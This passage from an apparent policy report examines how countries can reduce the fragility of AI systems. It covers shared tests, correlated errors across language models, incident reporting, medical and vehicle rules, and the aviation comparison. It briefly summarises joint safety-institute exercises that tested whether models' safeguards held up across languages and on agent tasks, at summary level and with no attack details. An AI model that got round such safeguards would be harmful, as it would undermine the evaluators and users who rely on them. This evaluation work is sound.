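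Despite these reasons, a regulator could still standardize the test without setting a required score. It could require every supplier of a sepsis model to report how many cases the model catches six hours before onset, first with complete records and then with lactate results arriving three hours late. All suppliers would use the same definition of sepsis and the same false-alarm rate. Hospitals could then compare products on equal terms and set their own required scores.

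## How could countries reduce fragility together?

A government can regulate AI systems used on its own territory, but it has little reason to pay for repairs that mostly help people elsewhere. Suppose a company sells one medical model in 20 countries of equal size. A weakness in the model causes $10 million of harm a year, and fixing it would cost $2 million a year. If the weakness costs the company only $1 million a year in lost sales and compensation, the company won't fix it. Each country suffers $500,000 of the harm, so none would gain by paying for the fix alone. If the countries shared the cost, they could avoid $10 million of harm a year for $2 million.

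Regulators of a large market can sometimes solve this problem for everyone. If the European Union makes a company repair a model, the company may sell the repaired version everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs more. Cooperation helps less with local faults. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways without a treaty, and a foreign regulator won't notice that one hospital's laboratory has become slow. Countries therefore gain most from cooperating on models that many of them use.

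### Does competition punish careful developers?

Governments may hesitate to require more testing because they fear that foreign rivals will get ahead. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, points to a widespread desire in the United States to lock in the country's technological dominance.

Suppose two companies in different countries each decide whether to spend six months on robustness tests before a release. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars.

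| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 8 | 4 |
| The company skips the tests | 10 | 6 |

The company earns 2 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both companies skip them, each earns 6 million instead of the 8 million it would earn if both tested. Their governments could fix this by agreeing to require the tests in both countries.

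However, reliability can win customers. If buyers' preference for a tested product adds 3 million to its maker's profit, a company that tests earns 11 or 7 million instead of 8 or 4, and testing is more profitable whatever the rival does. This works only if buyers can tell which product is reliable. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, and the Michigan team published a much lower score for it three years after its release. Epic released a better version the following year, which is consistent with published tests putting pressure on suppliers, though the timing doesn't prove it.

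Common public tests can therefore weaken the race even if no country agrees to slow down. They help less when the people at risk aren't the customers, such as children getting off a school bus, who can't choose which taxi company's cars drive past.

### When several systems fail together

If three systems fail independently, each on 5% of cases, all three fail together on only 0.0125% of cases (0.05³), whereas three copies of one system fail together on 5%. The average number of failures is the same, and one repair fixes all the copies. But the copies can't serve as backups for one another, and a fault can hit every customer on the same day.

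*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each company and still leave society worse off than noisier independent judgements would.

Buying models from different suppliers may not make their failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different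 companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) similarly argues that if two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict, even if neither influenced the other.

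This caveat matters for explaining the agreement but not for estimating how often a backup will fail. Suppose three separately built models each fail on 41% of the hardest tenth of patients and 1% of the rest, or 5% overall, and their errors are independent within each group. All three then fail together on about 0.7% of patients (0.1 × 0.41³), 55 times the rate for fully independent systems. A hospital or government that wants a backup should therefore run both systems on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

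When models make similar judgements, the same people can also be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked people at random (0.75²⁰). Some of that gap is harmless, because all the employers used the same job description and some applicants may have been unsuitable. But applicants whom the models misjudge have few other employers to try.

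### Power grids that need AI that needs power

Pendleton and colleagues apply the argument about shared suppliers to critical infrastructure. Operators increasingly use AI to manage electricity grids, transport and communications, and a handful of companies make most of the investment. AI in turn depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. If grid software contributes to a blackout, the blackout may cut off the data centre that runs it. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

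They want operators to start using established methods for introducing risky technology before it becomes too expensive to reverse course. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those companies are still struggling with the resulting cyberattacks. A simple backup controller that staff have practised using would be one such precaution.

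Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations primarily to American governments, companies and other organisations, but consider them relevant elsewhere. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, likewise assesses AI infrastructure against the US government's criteria for a critical sector. American measures would only partly protect a country that rents American models. Its hospitals might benefit from a sturdier data centre, but its government would have no say over which customers get service first after an outage.

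### What have joint tests achieved?

Countries cooperate most directly on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network has published three joint exercises, beginning with a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in 2024.

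In the 2025 language exercise, institutes tested whether two models' safeguards still worked when the language changed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts for tests in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. The exercise also showed why a country can't just translate another country's test. For example, a literal translation may leave English names in a Korean sentence, making it a poorer test of how the model treats Korean.

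The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a safety pass rate of about 40% in English. Two other models judged the results and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. If a judge is wrong in 25% of cases, a true pass rate of 40% could be measured as anything from 15% to 65%, depending on which way the judge errs. In the cybersecurity part, bugs in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so a failed task didn't always mean the model lacked the skill.

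These findings about how to test were useful, and in July 2026 the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. But the published reports keep the models' scores anonymous, so buyers can't use them to choose between products. The exercises also covered harmful requests and hacking tasks, which don't show how a model would handle a new scanner or late laboratory results. Members don't have to act on the results, and they keep their own aims. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A study published that November had found no later joint exercise.

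### Sharing reports of failures

A regulator that hears about failures abroad can check for similar ones at home, but for this to work well, reports need to describe incidents in the same way. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a reporting format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They collected 88 possible items from four existing systems and kept 29, seven of which are mandatory. The format is voluntary for countries and doesn't replace their own laws.

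The framework covers both incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would count as a hazard.

So far, the OECD's monitor has mainly collected incidents from news stories, though under the 2025 framework people would later be able to submit reports. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks how much attention each receives. News coverage is a poor measure of fragility because reporters tend to cover visible failures, such as a blocked road, and miss less visible ones, such as a badly calibrated sepsis score.

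Companies know more than journalists do, but they have reasons not to share it. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, argues that companies avoid recording harms because injured people could use the records in court. The database's founders had hoped that many organisations would run linked collections, but after eight years this largely hadn't happened. Some leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share vulnerabilities and threats with each other, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. It also covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it wouldn't help a hospital with a faulty risk score.

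### Which agreements bind anyone?

Medical regulators have agreed on principles that address several causes of fragility. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep test data separate from training data, test under realistic clinical conditions, and monitor the model once it is in use. In 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include Brazil, China and the European Union, issued its own version. The principles are not legally binding and do not set scores that a model must reach.

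Security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint advice on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information, and never giving them unrestricted access. This would limit agents to a narrow operating domain, but organisations are free to ignore the advice. The five countries are also close intelligence allies, so their agreement is weak evidence that rivals could agree.

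Vehicle rules go further, because under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a country that chooses to apply a regulation must accept cars that another participating country has approved under it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and governments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. When another car cuts in, the automated system must avoid any collision that the regulation's model of a careful human driver could have avoided. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that the other car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, and a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time.

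| Arrangement | Who agreed to it | Does it bind? | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing network | Nine countries and the EU | No | Three published exercises and a guide |
| OECD incident format | Members of the Global Partnership on AI | No | A common format and a monitor of news reports |
| Medical-device principles | Three regulators in 2021, a wider forum in 2025 | No | Ten principles that regulators can build on |
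| UN Regulation 157 | Countries that choose to apply it | Yes | Approved cars, the first in Germany in 2021 |
| Security advice on agents | Agencies in five countries | No | Recommendations |

The binding agreement is also the narrowest. Governments could write a test for one car cutting in front of another because they could describe the manoeuvre with a few distances and speeds. The United States and China haven't joined the 1958 agreement, so it doesn't apply to Waymo's taxis in America. Both countries belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which members develop common technical rules but don't have to accept one another's approvals.

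### Is aviation a good model?

Rival countries can share both rules and investigations, as they do in aviation. The Chicago Convention, which 52 countries signed in 1944, led to a UN agency that now has 193 members. Under its rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built can take part. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The country where an aircraft was designed certifies it, and other countries usually rely heavily on that certification.

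Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that airline passenger deaths fell from one per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, an improvement of about 39 times. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, so the improvement is not all due to shared investigation.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in the system. American regulators had certified the plane without properly evaluating its MCAS software, and other countries had relied on that certification. After the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, China grounded the plane within a day, the European Union a day later and the United States a day after that. Ethiopia led the investigation and sent the flight recorders to a French laboratory for reading. Relying on foreign approval had spread a dangerous design around the world, but countries could still stop relying on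 it quickly.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Everyone notices an airliner crash, whereas a hospital may never learn that a risk score delayed a patient's treatment. Airliners must carry flight recorders, but many AI systems keep no comparable log. Aircraft designs change little over the years, and changes need approval, while a software supplier may update a model every month.

A certificate from the country of design also carries less information for a medical model than for an aircraft. A wing obeys the same physics in Nairobi as in Seattle, but a medical model can work in one city and fail in the other because doctors order tests at different times. When investigators find a cracked part, airlines can inspect every aircraft for it, but a weakness in a neural network may have no patch, and an attacker may use the published report to exploit it.

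Driverless cars fit the aviation model better than most AI systems do, because their accidents are visible, they can carry recorders, and many run identical software. Countries could start by sharing their investigations of driverless-car accidents.

### Countries with little capacity to test

The review of mature medical models found no studies from low-income countries, where regulators often have few specialists. These regulators may accept a product because the United States or the European Union has approved it. Relying on foreign approval makes sense for electrical safety, since a second laboratory would find little that the first had missed. It's risky for a machine-learning model, because the approving country has, at best, tested it on different patients and equipment. The diabetic eye algorithm used in northern India, for example, missed far more cases in public screening than in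 validation.

A regulator doesn't need many patients to detect a failure that large. Suppose a supplier promises a sensitivity of 87% and the true local figure is 60%. Among 50 people with the disease, the model should find about 43 or 44, but it will typically find about 30. If the regulator rejects any model that finds fewer than 40, it will reject this one more than 99% of the time, and it will wrongly reject a model that meets the promised sensitivity about one time in 20. If 5% of people have the disease, finding 50 patients requires screening about 1,000 people and having a specialist check the results. A country could therefore accept foreign evidence on how a company built its software, but insist on a local trial. It should also ask the foreign regulator for prompt notice of recalls.

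Countries would need regional laboratories to detect smaller losses in sensitivity. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a country with 70 ill patients can detect a fall from 90% to 80% but not a smaller one, while ten such countries together could detect a fall to 87%. The laboratory would also have to report each country's results separately, because the average would be 87% even if sensitivity fell to 60% in one country and stayed at 90% in the other nine.

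Money and computers are only part of the difficulty. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans of fetuses for a study led from Barcelona. No African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis, even though the analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card and so didn't require expensive hardware. By contrast, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, controlled its own test of speech recognition, part of which needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. All 12 projects relied on temporary resources, which makes it hard to keep testing as suppliers release new versions.

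Kenya's role in the joint exercises was limited in the same way. In the language exercise, Kenyan staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise, they also wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added local risks to the test. But there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models, and the scoring methods, which came from elsewhere, were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. There is no record that Canada ran the models either, so national income alone doesn't explain how the work was divided. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

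Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. They also want several years of funding for permanent African institutions, with their own computing and the power to choose what to test. Their evidence that control leads to independence is weaker than it looks, because they define independence partly as the ability to run tests. But the practical case is sound, because a laboratory that can't rerun a test after an update can't tell its government whether the new version still works.

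### Objections to common standards

Common standards may favour large companies. If a required test costs $500,000, a supplier with 500 hospital customers spends $1,000 per customer, while a newcomer with five spends $100,000 per customer. But separate national tests would be worse for the newcomer, because selling in ten countries could cost $5 million. This matters now because California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One test that all ten countries accept would help small companies most, especially if governments paid for the test data. Large companies can still afford to send more engineers to the committees that write the standards, so governments would need to fund other participants.

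Countries that need unanimous agreement may also settle for what the least demanding country will accept. They can largely avoid this by standardising only the test and letting each country set its own pass mark. This doesn't work when countries recognise one another's approvals. For example, a country that applies a UN vehicle regulation must admit a car that meets it, even if the country wanted a stricter rule. Its main alternative is to stop applying the regulation.

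Sharing results could also help attackers. The Canadian institute in the testing network recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as successful ways around a model's safeguards. Withholding test questions also prevents developers from training their models on them. But outsiders then can't repeat the test, so they have to trust the evaluators.

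Customers can often act on a warning without knowing how an attack works. If a customer such as a bank needs to test its own adapted copy of a model against the attack, a shared laboratory could run the test and report the result without revealing the method.
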